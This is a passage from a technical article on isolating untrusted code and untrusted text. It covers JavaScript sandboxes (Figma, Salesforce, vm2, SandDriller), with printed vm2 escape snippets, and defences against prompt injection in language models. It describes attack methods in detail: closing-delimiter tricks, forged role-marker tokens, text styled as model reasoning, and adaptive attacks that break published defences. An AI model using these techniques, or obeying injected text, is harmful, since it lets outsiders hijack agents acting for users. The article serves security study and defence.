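The sponsors have since tried to get the idea accepted in pieces. One piece, an object that represents a module's source code before it runs, is in TC39's *ECMAScript Module Phase Imports* (2026), which was at Stage 2.7 in April 2026. Another, *New Global*, would let a program create a global object with its own `eval` and `Function`. Together they would give SES a more reliable basis than searching the guest's text, though neither would isolate a guest on its own.

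ShadowRealm, a related proposal that Miller also sponsors, advanced further in the standards process but later returned to an earlier stage. It would let a program create a new realm, with its own global object and built-ins, and run code there directly, without the delay of sending messages to an iframe. Functions can cross between realms only inside wrappers, much as in a membrane.

ShadowRealm reached Stage 3 in July 2021, and Firefox had an experimental version, off by default, in August 2022. Work on integrating it with the rest of the browser then stalled. *ShadowRealm*, a Mozilla presentation by Minor, proposed moving it back to Stage 2 because there were too few tests and the integration might affect a lot of page-handling code. By February 2025 it was at Stage 2.7, according to TC39's draft *ShadowRealm API* (2025), and it remained there in 2026, when Marquis's *Banishing JavaScript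 to the ShadowRealm* (2026) announced a conference talk about whether it would be useful in practice.

The committee's own questions are apparently settled. In February 2025 Igalia, a company whose engineers work on the proposal, reported that the remaining step was to find out whether browser makers wanted to build the web part. Browser makers have not been eager to build it. *Enable ShadowRealm* (Ms2ger, 2024) requested the feature in WebKit, Safari's engine. A WebKit developer replied that "we are really conservative about enabling this" and wanted to hear from other browser makers first.

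Supporters and browser makers also disagree about what ShadowRealm is for. Igalia suggests using it for user-supplied plugins and protection against malicious packages, but Chrome's developers announced a prototype in December 2024 for running trusted code. Chromium's *Intent to Prototype* (2024) warns that it "is not a generic sandboxing primitive for security purposes", because code inside and outside share a process and its memory. SES's documentation similarly advises hosts to give a guest with a precise clock its own process. Chrome's developers are right to be cautious about secrets. But a boundary inside the process is still useful for a host that mainly wants to stop a careless or malicious package from changing its objects, and a separate process for each of a thousand packages would be impractical.

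## Figma, Salesforce and vm2: sandboxes that share an engine with their host

A JavaScript engine, such as V8 in Chrome and Node.js, is the program that runs JavaScript. Caja and SES run guest code on the host's own engine, which keeps the code fast and lets guest and host share objects. Figma, Salesforce and vm2, a Node.js library, all started with this approach. Figma abandoned it in 2019 after outsiders found holes in its sandbox. Salesforce kept it but redesigned its sandbox, and vm2's maintainers are still patching escapes.

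### Why Figma did not use iframes

Figma makes a design tool that runs in the browser. Outside developers can write plugins for it, for example to check colour contrast or translate text. In Figma's *How to build a plugin system on the web*, the engineer Rudi Chen describes three attempts to run these plugins safely.

Figma first put each plugin in an iframe with a null origin, which matches no site. The plugin could reach the user's design only by exchanging messages with the page. Each exchange took about 0.1 milliseconds, which was too slow to repeat for every property a plugin might read. Plugins therefore asked for a copy of the document, changed it and sent the changes back. Figma worked on this version for about a month and invited testers.

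The testers had trouble with `await`, the keyword that makes a program wait for an answer. Figma expected many plugin authors to be designers with little training in programming. Using `await` once at the start and once at the end would have been manageable. But resizing a frame in Figma can also move the things inside it, and the rules for that existed only in Figma's compiled code. A plugin that needed the new positions had to send its changes and fetch the document again. Copying Microsoft's design system file also took 14 seconds before a plugin could start, even one that only swapped two items.

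Figma decided that plugins had to run in the page, on the same thread as the editor. A plugin stuck in an endless loop would therefore freeze the editor. Figma accepted this risk because plugins ran only when a user started one, so the user would know what had caused the freeze.

For its second attempt, the team compiled Duktape, a small JavaScript interpreter, to WebAssembly. WebAssembly is a low-level code format that browsers run in a separate block of memory, with no access to the page except through functions the host supplies. Duktape had no page or network functions to remove, so Chen considered its security easy to reason about. However, it ran plugins more slowly than the browser's engine, which compiles JavaScript to machine code, and the browser's debugging tools did not work with it.

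The third attempt used Agoric's Realms shim, the predecessor of today's SES. The shim created an iframe from the page's own origin to supply a second set of built-in objects, not to act as a barrier. It then ran the plugin inside a `with` statement, which decides where JavaScript looks up names. The lookups went to a Proxy, an object that runs a function the programmer chooses whenever code reads one of its properties. The Proxy returned `undefined` for every name that Figma had not approved, such as `document`. Figma chose the Realms shim because plugins ran at full speed and developers could use the browser's debugger.

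### A sandbox that Figma could swap

A host using the Realms shim had to be very careful. If Figma let plugins print messages by passing in a function created outside the sandbox, such as `console.log`, a plugin could follow that function's prototype to the page's own built-in objects and then to its global variables. Wrapping `console.log` in another function created outside the sandbox did not help, because the plugin could do the same with the wrapper. Figma had to create the wrapper inside the sandbox and convert any errors that crossed the boundary.

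Chen's team wrote a small interface that treated the sandbox as if it were a separate machine, so that engineers adding plugin features would not have to worry about where each object came from. Figma's code could create a number, a string or an empty object in the sandbox and get back a handle, a token that stood for the value without giving access to it. To pass in a point, the code created an empty object and then set its coordinates one at a time. The version for the Realms shim took about 500 lines, which the team could audit carefully. Engineers built everything else on top of the interface.

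The Duktape interpreter could work behind the same interface. Chen wrote that the Realms shim might have an undiscovered flaw, and that Duktape remained a valid backup that Figma could switch to without rewriting its features or breaking existing plugins.

### Nine days in September 2019

On Saturday 14 September 2019, someone disclosed a flaw in the Realms shim in a public GitHub issue. Agoric fixed it the same day, and Figma stopped approving new plugins. On Monday a private advisory described further flaws. Figma's *An update on plugin security* (2019) explains that these flaws caused the shim to confuse objects from inside the sandbox with objects from outside. This could happen because one engine ran the code on both sides and treated them all as ordinary objects.

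Figma began work on a replacement that Monday. It chose QuickJS, a newer JavaScript engine written in C, and compiled it to WebAssembly. On Tuesday it deployed Agoric's patch for the first flaw. On Wednesday it blocked updates to existing plugins, because updates reached every user immediately, and a developer who knew of a flaw could have exploited it through one. Figma switched to QuickJS on 25 September, nine days after starting. It audited the published plugins and found no evidence that any had exploited the flaws.

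Figma could move this quickly because its plugin API already worked through handles. If the API had passed live objects to plugins, Figma would have had to redesign it first, and its users would have depended on each new patch in the meantime.

With QuickJS, a plugin's object is just bytes in WebAssembly's memory, which the browser's engine cannot treat as one of the page's own objects. The new sandbox was "somewhat slower for certain plugins", but Figma published no measurements. Developers could also no longer debug plugins as conveniently as other web code. Agoric had fixed all the known flaws by then, so Figma could have gone back. It kept QuickJS because it considered a separate engine inherently safer and because switching again would disrupt plugin developers.

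A separate interpreter only helps if the host keeps its own objects out of it. Borkent's *SCI sandboxing on JS host considered unsafe* warns against using his Clojure interpreter as a sandbox in JavaScript programs. Scripts in the interpreter handle the host's real JavaScript values, so a script can follow `constructor` twice from any string and reach the host's `Function`, which runs strings as code.

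QuickJS also doesn't control what a plugin does with the access Figma gives it. Many plugins need a window or a network connection, so Figma lets each one open a null-origin iframe. The plugin's code in the iframe exchanges messages with its code that can read the design. A malicious plugin could therefore read a confidential design and send it to its author without escaping from either sandbox. As a partial remedy, Figma lets an organisation's administrators choose which plugins employees may run.

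### Lightning Locker and Lightning Web Security

Salesforce sells business software whose pages can combine components from Salesforce, the customer's developers and other companies. Its older sandbox, Lightning Locker, resembled Caja. It wrapped `window`, `document` and the page's elements in safer versions, and a component could access only the elements it had created.

According to Salesforce's *How Lightning Web Security Compares to Lightning Locker*, the wrappers could slow components down, especially when one component passed an array to another. They also stopped some libraries from working. Components could not read iframe content, even where the browser allowed it, or define custom elements, which are new HTML tags with their own behaviour.

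The newer system, Lightning Web Security (LWS), groups components by namespace, a name that identifies the vendor. Each namespace gets its own JavaScript environment, so a library can modify the built-in objects there without affecting other vendors' components.

LWS gives components what looks like the ordinary `window` and `document`, but alters selected browser functions. Salesforce calls these alterations "distortions". Some filter the data a component can read, some remove malicious code from HTML, and others hide a property.

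Salesforce's *How Lightning Web Security Works* gives the example of a component in the namespace `c` that stores the cookie `foo=1`. LWS saves it in the browser as `LSKey-c$foo`. When the component reads its cookies, LWS removes the prefix and returns `foo=1`, along with any other cookies from the same namespace. A component from another vendor cannot read this cookie. Components don't have to handle the prefix themselves, so code written for an ordinary page continues to work.

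Components can now define custom elements, use third-party ones, read iframes and import code from other namespaces. Salesforce also says that they run faster, but the comparison includes no figures. But LWS does not support Lightning Out, which shows Salesforce components on other sites. It also does not let customers return to an older version of its rules if an update breaks something, as Locker did.

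Under the new design, Salesforce has to maintain a list of distortions, each of which removes an already known danger. If browser makers add a function that reaches outside a vendor's environment, Salesforce has to notice it and write a distortion for it, much as Caja's developers had to keep up with new syntax.

The evidence of actual bypasses is limited. In *Sanddriller*, AlHamdan and Staicu (2023) found several ways out of the server-side version of near-membrane, the library Salesforce wrote to separate JavaScript environments. Some were as simple as using the keyword `this`. When they reported one, the maintainers replied that they knew of the problem and that neither Salesforce nor its customers used the library. AlHamdan and Staicu thought the documentation should have warned that the library was a prototype. They showed that the server-side version was unsafe, but not that a component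 can escape from LWS in a browser.

### How an error lets code out of vm2

vm2 runs untrusted JavaScript inside a Node.js program, for example in a service whose users can write their own scripts. In October 2022, npm recorded about 3.5 million downloads of it a week. It builds on Node's own `vm` module, which gives guest code a separate global object but whose documentation tells developers not to use it for untrusted code. A guest can escape from the `vm` module in one line:

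```
this.constructor.constructor("return process")().exit()
```

The host created the object that `this` refers to, so following `constructor` twice leads to the host's `Function`. Code made with that `Function` can use the host's global variables, including `process`, which controls the running program. The guest uses `process` to shut the program down, but it could instead load the `child_process` module and run any command on the computer.

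vm2 prevents this with a membrane of Proxies around every host object that a guest can reach. The membrane fails if a single host object gets through unwrapped. AlHamdan and Staicu studied 15 earlier escapes from vm2 and found that an unwrapped host object, which they call a foreign reference, had caused every one.

Errors are a common source of such references. An error is an object like any other, and the engine creates one whenever something goes wrong, including at moments that vm2's authors did not foresee. The following escape, slightly simplified, comes from GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/Vm2 package* and worked in January 2026:

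```
const bad = new Error();
bad.name = Symbol();
const promise = (async () => bad.stack)();
promise.catch(e => {
  const HostFunction = e.constructor.constructor;
  HostFunction("return process")();
});
```

The guest sets an error's name to a symbol, which JavaScript does not automatically convert to text. When the guest reads `bad.stack`, Node tries to write a description of the error and fails. Because Node does this work outside the sandbox, the failure produces a second error that belongs to the host.

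vm2 should have cleaned that second error before the guest saw it. It did so in its own version of promises, the objects that deliver a result or an error later. But an `async` function returns a promise that comes directly from the engine, which vm2 did not check. The guest received the host's error, followed `constructor` twice and had the host's `Function`. From there it could do anything the Node program could do, whatever the host had withheld from it.

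### vm2's escapes, closure and return

In the year before July 2023, GitHub published eight security advisories for vm2, seven of them within four months. Vonblankenburg (2023), in *The indomitable maintainer spirit versus the indifferent cruelty of JavaScript*, writes that there had been none in the project's first eight years. But escapes were already known, since AlHamdan and Staicu had collected their 15 from public databases and the project's own discussions.

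In the spring of 2023, each patched version of vm2 turned out to have another flaw. Sophos' *Popular server side javascript security sandbox vm2 patches remote execution hole* describes a flaw in a function meant to clean up after errors in background tasks. A guest could deliberately cause an error and use the function to run its own code, and a South Korean doctoral student published two working examples. Version 3.9.15 fixed this, but OSV's *CVE-2023-29199* (2023) then reported that 3.9.15 let errors from the host through without cleaning them. Version 3.9.16 had a similar flaw in its error handler, and 3.9.17 had one in its use of Proxies.

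On 12 July GitHub published two more escapes. One again got around vm2's checks on promises, according to OSV's *CVE-2023-37466* (2023). Patrik Simek, the owner, ended the project, writing that the team faced "an escape so complicated that fixing it seems impossible". XmiliaH, the project's main contributor, explained that Node intercepted some calls from the sandbox, so vm2 could not wrap what they passed. More volunteers could not have solved the problem while vm2 depended on Node's `vm` module. More than 200,000 projects on GitHub used vm2 at the time.

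The maintainers revived vm2 in late October 2025, according to heise online's *JavaScript Sandbox vm2*, and in January 2026 they patched the escape shown above. By March they were warning developers in vm2's README to expect new escapes. They recommended stronger isolation for code from completely untrusted sources, and vm2 only for cases like plugins from authors the host has vetted.

The warning was accurate. In May, *vm2 Node.js Library Vulnerabilities Enable Sandbox Escape and Arbitrary Code Execution* (Lakshmanan, 2026) reported a dozen critical flaws, which version 3.11.2 fixed. OSV's *GHSA-cfcw-xp6x-25gj* (2026) recorded another critical escape on 17 August. On 27 September, OffSeq's *vm2 before 3.12.2 contains an authorization bypass* (2026) described a flaw in how vm2 decides which outside modules sandboxed code may load.

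GitLab lists 45 vm2 advisories for 2026. Several describe ways around earlier fixes. For example, after the maintainers began cleaning `Error.cause`, which records what led to an error, two advisories described ways to bypass that fix.

Many of the others apply only if the host has allowed the guest to use certain Node modules. vm2 makes these modules read-only, so a guest can't replace their functions. But as with a hardened object in SES, the guest can still call those functions, which run with the full authority of the program. A guest with the cryptography module could make Node load a machine-code library supplied by the attacker. A guest with the module for encrypted connections could change which certificates the whole program trusted.

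vm2 also relied on lists of forbidden modules, and these had gaps. A host could allow every module except `fs`, the one for files, and a guest could still write files through `fs/promises`. One version's list of dangerous modules left out `child_process`.

The number of advisories depends partly on how many people are looking for vulnerabilities, so 45 in a year does not mean that vm2 became worse. But vm2's maintainers attribute the escapes to the many ways of getting from one JavaScript object to another, which no patch changes.

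### SandDriller: ordinary test programs as attacks

AlHamdan and Staicu of the CISPA Helmholtz Center for Information Security built SandDriller to find such escapes automatically. They had noticed that parts of earlier attacks looked harmless and only used obscure features of the language, so they started with 46,606 ordinary test programs, most from JavaScript's official test suite and the rest from V8's.

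SandDriller runs each program inside a sandbox, after adding checks at the points where a host object might reach the guest: function calls, caught errors and the arguments that functions receive. Each check follows every object reachable from the new one and looks for three signs of a leak:

- a secret value that the researchers had stored among the host's global variables
- `require`, the function that loads Node's modules
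- a chain of prototypes that ends outside the sandbox

If an object's prototype chain ends outside the sandbox, the program tries to use the object to change something in the host. SandDriller reports an escape only if a program has read or written something outside the sandbox, so it has no false alarms. It also generates up to five variants of each program, in which a function throws an error as soon as it starts, because nine of 27 known exploits used a similar trick.

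The researchers tested six sandboxes. They ran five on three versions of Node.js and the sixth, ADsafe, in a browser. The runs took about 17 hours and included more than three billion checks.

| Sandbox | Runs that escaped | Runs that crashed the host |
|---|---|---|
| vm2 | 82 | 22 |
| Realms shim | 115 | 0 |
| safe-eval | 35,536 | 22 |
| near-membrane (server-side) | 39,570 | 4 |
| ADsafe | 45,287 | 0 |
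| SES | 0 | 0 |

These figures are counts of runs, and thousands of runs could exploit the same mistake. After sorting the runs by hand, AlHamdan and Staicu reported eight previously unknown escapes and two crashes. The large numbers for safe-eval, near-membrane and ADsafe came from simple escape routes such as `this`. ADsafe had relied on the checker JSLint to keep guest code away from prototypes, but newer versions of JSLint no longer did so.

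The escapes from vm2 and the Realms shim were harder to find. One vm2 escape used an `import` expression, the same feature that broke Caja in 2017. In the Realms shim, a guest could supply its own function for formatting errors. When an error occurred, the sandbox's code triggered that function and passed it a host object. In one of the crashes, a guest in vm2 could stop the whole Node program with two lines of code that were harmless when run outside the sandbox.

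Another escape came from Node itself. A guest function called itself until the engine ran out of stack space, then caught the error and read the description of a second error. The escape failed without that last step, even though it looked pointless. AlHamdan and Staicu suspect that Node's C++ code created additional errors while preparing the description. A membrane could not catch these errors because they appeared inside the sandbox without crossing its boundary. Node's developers replied that the `vm` module had never promised security, so each sandbox had to work around the problem itself.

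The researchers had not run the tool on SandTrap, but they shared their findings with its developers, and three of the attacks worked there too. After the reports, Agoric's developers, who had already moved on to SES, declared the Realms shim obsolete.

SandDriller broke five of the six sandboxes, all but SES. Only SES froze the built-in objects, which AlHamdan and Staicu suggest may give better isolation. The result is encouraging for SES but not conclusive. SES also had the most runs that ended in an error or timed out, so many of the test programs never got far enough to attack it, and SandDriller cannot prove that a sandbox has no escapes. Since then, SES has had two flaws that let code get around its compartments, one in 2023 and one in 2025.

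### Isolates, processes and virtual machines

V8 can run several isolates, separate instances of the engine with their own memory. An object in one isolate does not exist in another, so a stray error has no prototype leading back to the host. The library isolated-vm, which Simek recommended to vm2's users, lets Node programs run guests this way. A separate process isolates the guest further, since the operating system keeps its memory apart and can stop it if it runs forever. The drawback of both approaches is that host and guest usually have to copy data to each other, as in Figma's first attempt.

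Developers have mostly preferred convenience. In October 2022, isolated-vm had about 12,000 downloads a week, less than half a per cent of vm2's. AlHamdan and Staicu attribute this to stronger sandboxes being slower and harder to share complex data with.

These boundaries can fail through the interface the host adds. isolated-vm let a host give a guest a reference to a host function, such as the one for stopping a process. AlHamdan and Staicu showed that a guest could read the reference's `constructor` property and use it to run any code in the host, as in vm2. The maintainers first answered that users already knew about the danger, but they fixed it after the researchers pointed to real programs that were vulnerable. Another library, jailed, put guests in a separate process but left Node's powerful built-in functions available there, so guests could use them without escaping.

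The engine can also have flaws. isolated-vm's README advises developers to keep Node up to date because there are always new ways to crash or exploit V8 with plain JavaScript. WebAssembly engines can have flaws too. The Hacker News' *Two Critical Wasmtime Flaws Could Let Malicious WebAssembly Modules Escape Sandboxes* (2026) reported in October on two mistakes in the compiler of Wasmtime, a program that runs WebAssembly outside the browser. Figma's plugins use the browser's WebAssembly, so these flaws did not affect them, but a similar mistake in a browser could.

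A virtual machine gives the guest a simulated computer with its own operating system, but even this is not a perfect boundary. The same month, The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) described a flaw that let a guest read the host's memory in sandboxes the cloud company Vercel was running for customers. Researchers ran code on the host only in laboratory tests.

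An attacker needs a flaw in a compiler, an engine or an operating system to break these boundaries directly, while code inside vm2 may need only one badly handled error to escape. These boundaries are therefore better for running untrusted code, provided the host is just as careful about what it passes through them. AlHamdan and Staicu, like the developers of SES, recommend running a language-based sandbox inside a separate process or thread.

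## Marking untrusted text for the model: delimiters and training

A host can run an untrusted guest program in a separate process and exchange only copies of data with it. A developer can't separate a stranger's email from the user's request this way, because the same language model has to read both to summarize the email. Many defences against prompt injection therefore leave the two texts together and try to help the model tell them apart.

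### One sequence of tokens

A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, each with its own number. The developer's instructions (the system prompt), the user's request and any fetched emails reach it as one sequence of tokens. The software around the model puts markers between these texts to give each one a role, such as system, user or tool. Many models have reserved tokens for these markers.

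The model converts every token into an embedding, a long list of numbers. The word "send" gets the same embedding in the developer's rules as in a stranger's email. In each later layer, the model updates each position by adding weighted contributions from the positions before it, regardless of who wrote the text. It uses the results to compute whether to call a tool. The markers can change the weights, but they don't block the email's contribution. Blocking it entirely would prevent the model from summarizing the email. In an essay that Willison (2025) quotes, the security researchers Bruce Schneier and Barath Raghavan write that "no mechanism exists to mark token privileges".

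### Delimiters and spotlighting

The simplest defence is to put the email between delimiters, such as an opening and a closing tag, and tell the model not to obey anything between them. But an attacker can include a closing tag in the email, so that the text after it appears to be outside the delimiters. Spotlighting, which Hines and colleagues proposed in 2024, marks or transforms the untrusted text. *Intent-Aware Protection for AI Agents* (Copty, Haiby and colleagues, 2026) describes its aim as preventing such text from being mistaken for an authoritative instruction. Another method, prompt sandwiching, repeats the user's request after the untrusted text.

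*Can LLMs Separate Instructions from Data?* (Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2024) measures how well models keep instructions and data apart when nobody is attacking them. In one of its 9,160 test cases, the model has to judge whether a text about a product launch is positive or negative, but the text also contains an unrelated request to name a group of crows. If the answer contains the word "murder", the model has carried out the request instead of treating it as part of the text.

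They run each case twice, with the extra request among the instructions and then in the data. The separation score is:

```
cases answered as an instruction but not as data
------------------------------------------------
       cases answered as an instruction
```

They also report utility, which is how often the model answered the request when it was a proper instruction. The averages for seven open models were:

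| Method | Separation | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| System and user roles only | 37.5% | 67.8% |
| Best prompt with delimiters or warnings | 52.6% | 62.3% |
| Automatically optimised prompt | 44.7% | 69.9% |
| Further training | 95.5% | 50.0% |

Training taught models to separate instructions from data far better than prompting did, but it also made them less useful. Llama 2's utility fell from 83.3% to 16.5%. A good prompt raised GPT-4's separation from 20.8% to 95.3% and also raised its utility. However, Zverev and colleagues had used GPT-4 to write much of the test, which may have given it an advantage. Larger models were not generally better at separation, perhaps because they could carry out both tasks at once.

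These models are old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. The test is still useful because it measures a model's ordinary confusion separately from its resistance to attack.

### Why parameterized queries work

*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) compares prompt injection to an old weakness in payphones. When a caller hung up, the phone signalled the exchange with a 2600 Hz tone on the same line that carried the caller's voice. A caller discovered that he could make free calls by playing that tone on a toy whistle from a cereal box. Phone companies eventually ended this by moving the signals to a separate channel.

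Databases had the same problem with SQL, the language in which programs ask them for records. A careless program builds its query by joining pieces of text:

```
"SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = '" + name + "'"
```

If the customer is called O'Brien, the apostrophe ends the quoted name early, and the database tries to read "Brien" as part of the command. An attacker can use an apostrophe in the same way to add commands of his own. This is SQL injection. A parameterized query prevents it by leaving a gap for the name:

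```
SELECT * FROM customers WHERE name = ?
```

The database parses this template, treating the question mark as a placeholder for a single value, before the program sends the name. Whatever characters the name contains, the database can only compare it with other names, so nobody has to recognise a malicious one.

Narisetty, Kore and colleagues explain in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) why this solution doesn't carry over directly. SQL has a grammar that lets a parser distinguish commands from values, but natural language has no such grammar. A developer can pass the instructions and the email to a model as two separate inputs, but the model still processes them together, and no parser has fixed what the model will do by the time the email arrives.

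Users also want more flexibility from an assistant than from a database. A database never needs to treat a customer's name as a command. But one user may want an assistant to summarize Anna's email, and another may want it to do what Anna asks, so the same text is data for the first user and an instruction for the second.

### StruQ, SecAlign and instruction hierarchies

StruQ imitates a parameterized query as closely as an ordinary model allows. The developer supplies the instructions and data separately. A front end, the program that prepares the model's input, puts reserved delimiters around both and removes any copies of those delimiters from the data. The researchers then train the model on ordinary examples and on examples where the data contains an extra instruction and the correct answer ignores it.

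Handwritten attacks succeeded against StruQ less than 2% of the time. A stronger attack uses the model's own calculations to find changes to the injected text that make the model more likely to follow it. StruQ reduced this attack's success rate against Llama from 97% to 58%.

Chen, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024), in *SecAlign*, attribute StruQ's weakness to the way it trains the model. For an input *x* that contains an injection, StruQ minimises −log p(*y*ᵂ | *x*), where *y*ᵂ is the answer to the developer's instruction. This makes the right answer more likely, but a language model has so many possible answers that the answer to the injected instruction can remain fairly likely too. SecAlign therefore shows the model both answers and trains it to prefer the right one. A program can generate these pairs, so people don't have to label them.

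In the researchers' tests, handwritten attacks on SecAlign never succeeded, and optimised attacks mostly succeeded less than 10% of the time. SecAlign was trained only on simple attacks, so these results suggested it would also resist new ones. But *May I have your Attention?* (2025) presented attacks that exploited the models' design, and Narisetty and colleagues report that these broke StruQ, SecAlign and a successor, succeeding up to 85–95% of the time.

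An instruction hierarchy extends the idea to more than two levels. The system prompt outranks the user's messages, which outrank tool output. Developers train the model to follow the higher-ranking text when instructions conflict. OpenAI used this method in GPT-4o mini. Narisetty and colleagues cite tests in which existing attacks still reached success scores of 0.68 and 0.75, on a scale from 0 to 1.

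### Embeddings that show the role

Other researchers have changed the model's inputs to mark each token's role. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) rotates the embeddings of all untrusted tokens. It divides each of these embeddings into pairs of numbers and turns each pair by 90 degrees, so that (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The word "send" then has one embedding in an instruction and another in an email. The application decides which tokens to rotate, so nothing an attacker writes can undo the rotation.

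The rotation comes closer to a parameterized query than delimiters do, and it is a counterexample to Schneier and Raghavan's claim that nothing can mark a token's privileges. After ordinary training with no examples of attacks, it raised separation scores by 12 to 44 percentage points. It reduced the rate of successful injections from 14.7% to 4.9% on one benchmark and from 45.6% to 28.1% on another. An earlier design, ISE, instead adds a learned vector to each untrusted embedding, and it did little better than delimiters in these tests.

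The rotation gives the model a reliable label but doesn't guarantee that the later layers will use it. A database, by contrast, can't treat a value as a command once it has parsed the query.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, argue that training alone can never guarantee safety. They imagine an ideal classifier that sees one of the model's internal representations and has to guess whether it came from trusted or untrusted text. If both are equally common, its error rate is:

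```
error = ½ × (1 − TV)
```

TV, the total variation distance, measures how different the two kinds of representation are. It is 1 if they never overlap and 0 if they are distributed identically. At a TV of 0.98, even the ideal classifier is wrong 1% of the time. Pant and colleagues add that finite training can't guarantee how the model will respond to every possible encoding of the same text.

In an ordinary model, the embeddings of trusted and untrusted text are certain to overlap, because instructions and emails use many of the same words. Pant and colleagues assume, but don't prove, that the representations also overlap in later layers, where they reflect context as well. Their formula therefore doesn't estimate how often a real model will fail. The theorem also doesn't apply to models that keep trusted and untrusted text in separate pathways, or to systems like CaMeL, where software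 outside the model controls the tool calls.

### Forged markers and imitated style

Tokenizers, the programs that turn text into tokens, can create a mismatch like the one that let an escaped spelling of `window` past Caja's scan. *Same Bytes, Different Authority* (Zhan, Song and colleagues, 2026) studies emails and other tool results in which an attacker has typed a copy of the model's role markers. In Qwen3, the twelve characters of one marker can become either a single reserved token or six ordinary ones, and both versions look the same in the logs.

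Zhan and colleagues compared the two versions using identical text. On three of four model families, encoding the forged markers as ordinary tokens reduced successful attacks by 39 to 66 percentage points. On Qwen3-8B the reduction was only 8 points, because the model could still recognise the forged marker by reasoning about its text. When they suppressed that reasoning, the reduction grew to 50 points.

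A common setting tells the tokenizer to encode forged markers as ordinary text, but it covers only tokens that the model's configuration declares special. Of the 400 most-downloaded chat models on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, 255 had configurations that left out markers for tool output. Developers can fix that omission completely, as Google did with Caja's scan, and then test every declared marker.

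Even with a correct tokenizer, an attacker can imitate the reserved markers with other tokens. Zhan and colleagues searched for ordinary tokens whose embeddings resembled those of the markers, and found usable substitutes on three of the four model families. A list of forbidden markers therefore can't cover everything a model might treat as a marker.

Attackers also don't need to use markers. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, found that models judge where text comes from largely by its style. They trained simple classifiers to identify a text's role from a model's internal activity, using the same web text under every role so that the classifiers would learn only the effect of the markers. In a test on a conversation about gardening, passages of the model's own reasoning scored 85% as reasoning. When the researchers put the whole conversation inside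 user markers, those passages still scored 85% as reasoning and only 2% as user text.

An attacker can exploit this by writing text in the style of the model's reasoning. These forgeries succeeded 61% of the time in the researchers' tests, but only 10% of the time after another model changed their style and kept the argument. In 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where the classifiers found the least confusion about roles to 70% where they found the most.

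Ye and colleagues distinguish two reasons why a model might resist an injection. It may detect that the text came from a tool, which should protect it whatever the text contains. Or it may have learned during training that requests for password files are usually attacks, which helps only against attacks that resemble those it was trained on. A low attack success rate on a benchmark doesn't show which reason applies.

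Training a model to resist injections is less reliable than fixing a JavaScript checker. Once a programmer corrects a parser, it will decode the escaped spelling of `window` correctly every time, and anyone can confirm this by reading the code. Training a model against one injection slightly changes many of its weights. The model becomes less likely to obey that injection and probably others like it, but there is no rule to inspect and no way to test every rewording.

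### Attackers who know the defence

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed by someone who knows the defence. The developers of most of these defences had originally reported near-zero attack success rates, but they had tested against fixed lists of known attacks or used general attack methods that took no account of the defence.

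In Nasr and colleagues' automated attacks, a program repeatedly proposed an injection, scored the result, and used the score to choose the next one. The researchers also ran a competition in which more than 500 people tried to break the defences by hand. Most of the twelve defences failed more than 90% of the time.

Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1% of a benchmark's fixed attacks, but more than 95% of adaptive attacks. Many successful injections presented the attacker's goal as a step that the user's task required, so reminding the model of that task did not help. StruQ failed in every case the researchers tried, although the attacker's goal there was only to make the model print a fixed phrase. In a test with tools, the success rate of attacks on MetaSecAlign, a stronger successor to SecAlign, rose from 2% to 96% when the attacks were adaptive.

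Separate models that scan text for injections did little better. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. Automated search for attacks succeeded in 69% of a selected group of scenarios, while the human participants together succeeded in all of them.

Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers generous resources, and in some tests the attackers could see a detector's confidence score. A stranger who sends one email has much less information, so the study doesn't show how often these defences would fail in practice. Nasr and colleagues also warn against comparing the defences by their scores. But an attacker who can buy the same assistant can test attacks on his own copy before he sends anything, so a developer should not assume the attacker has only one attempt.

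### How often current models obey injected text

Training may still be very useful if it makes models rarely obey injected text. Even Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022 and has long warned about it, thinks that AI companies' training has made attacks much harder. In *163 posts tagged “prompt-injection”*, Willison (2026) describes a public challenge to extract a secret from an email assistant that used Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. All 6,000 attempts failed, though he adds that a more skilled attacker might still succeed.

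Anthropic's unusually detailed figures show how much the result depends on the setting. The table draws on two articles from The Decoder, *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, and two VentureBeat reports, on Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.8. "Safeguards" are additional protections around the model, and Gray Swan is a security firm that tests models.

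| Model and test | One attempt | Several attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63.0% after 100 |
| Opus 4.6, coding | 0% | 0% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, with safeguards | Not given | 57.1% after 200 |
| Opus 4.8, coding, no safeguards | 7.03% | Not given |
| Opus 4.8, coding, with safeguards | 2.09% | Not given |
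| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan general test | Not given | 5.5% after 15 |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan general test | Not given | 2.0% after 15 |

The model that withstood 6,000 emails failed in most cases when it operated a graphical interface and the attacker had 200 attempts. A single-attempt figure can also be misleading. If every attempt against Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of succeeding, an attacker would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within a hundred. The actual figures were lower, which suggests that attacks succeeded quickly in some scenarios and kept failing in others. A developer therefore needs to know which scenarios are weak, which an average doesn't show.

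Opus 5, which Anthropic released in July 2026, is much better at resisting prompt injection. According to The Decoder, no attack succeeded in 129 browser scenarios. Anthropic later described Mythos 5.1 as its most robust model so far on an outside benchmark for injections hidden in content an agent reads. But improvement has been uneven. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* lists weaker protection against prompt injection among the ways Mythos 5 was less safe.

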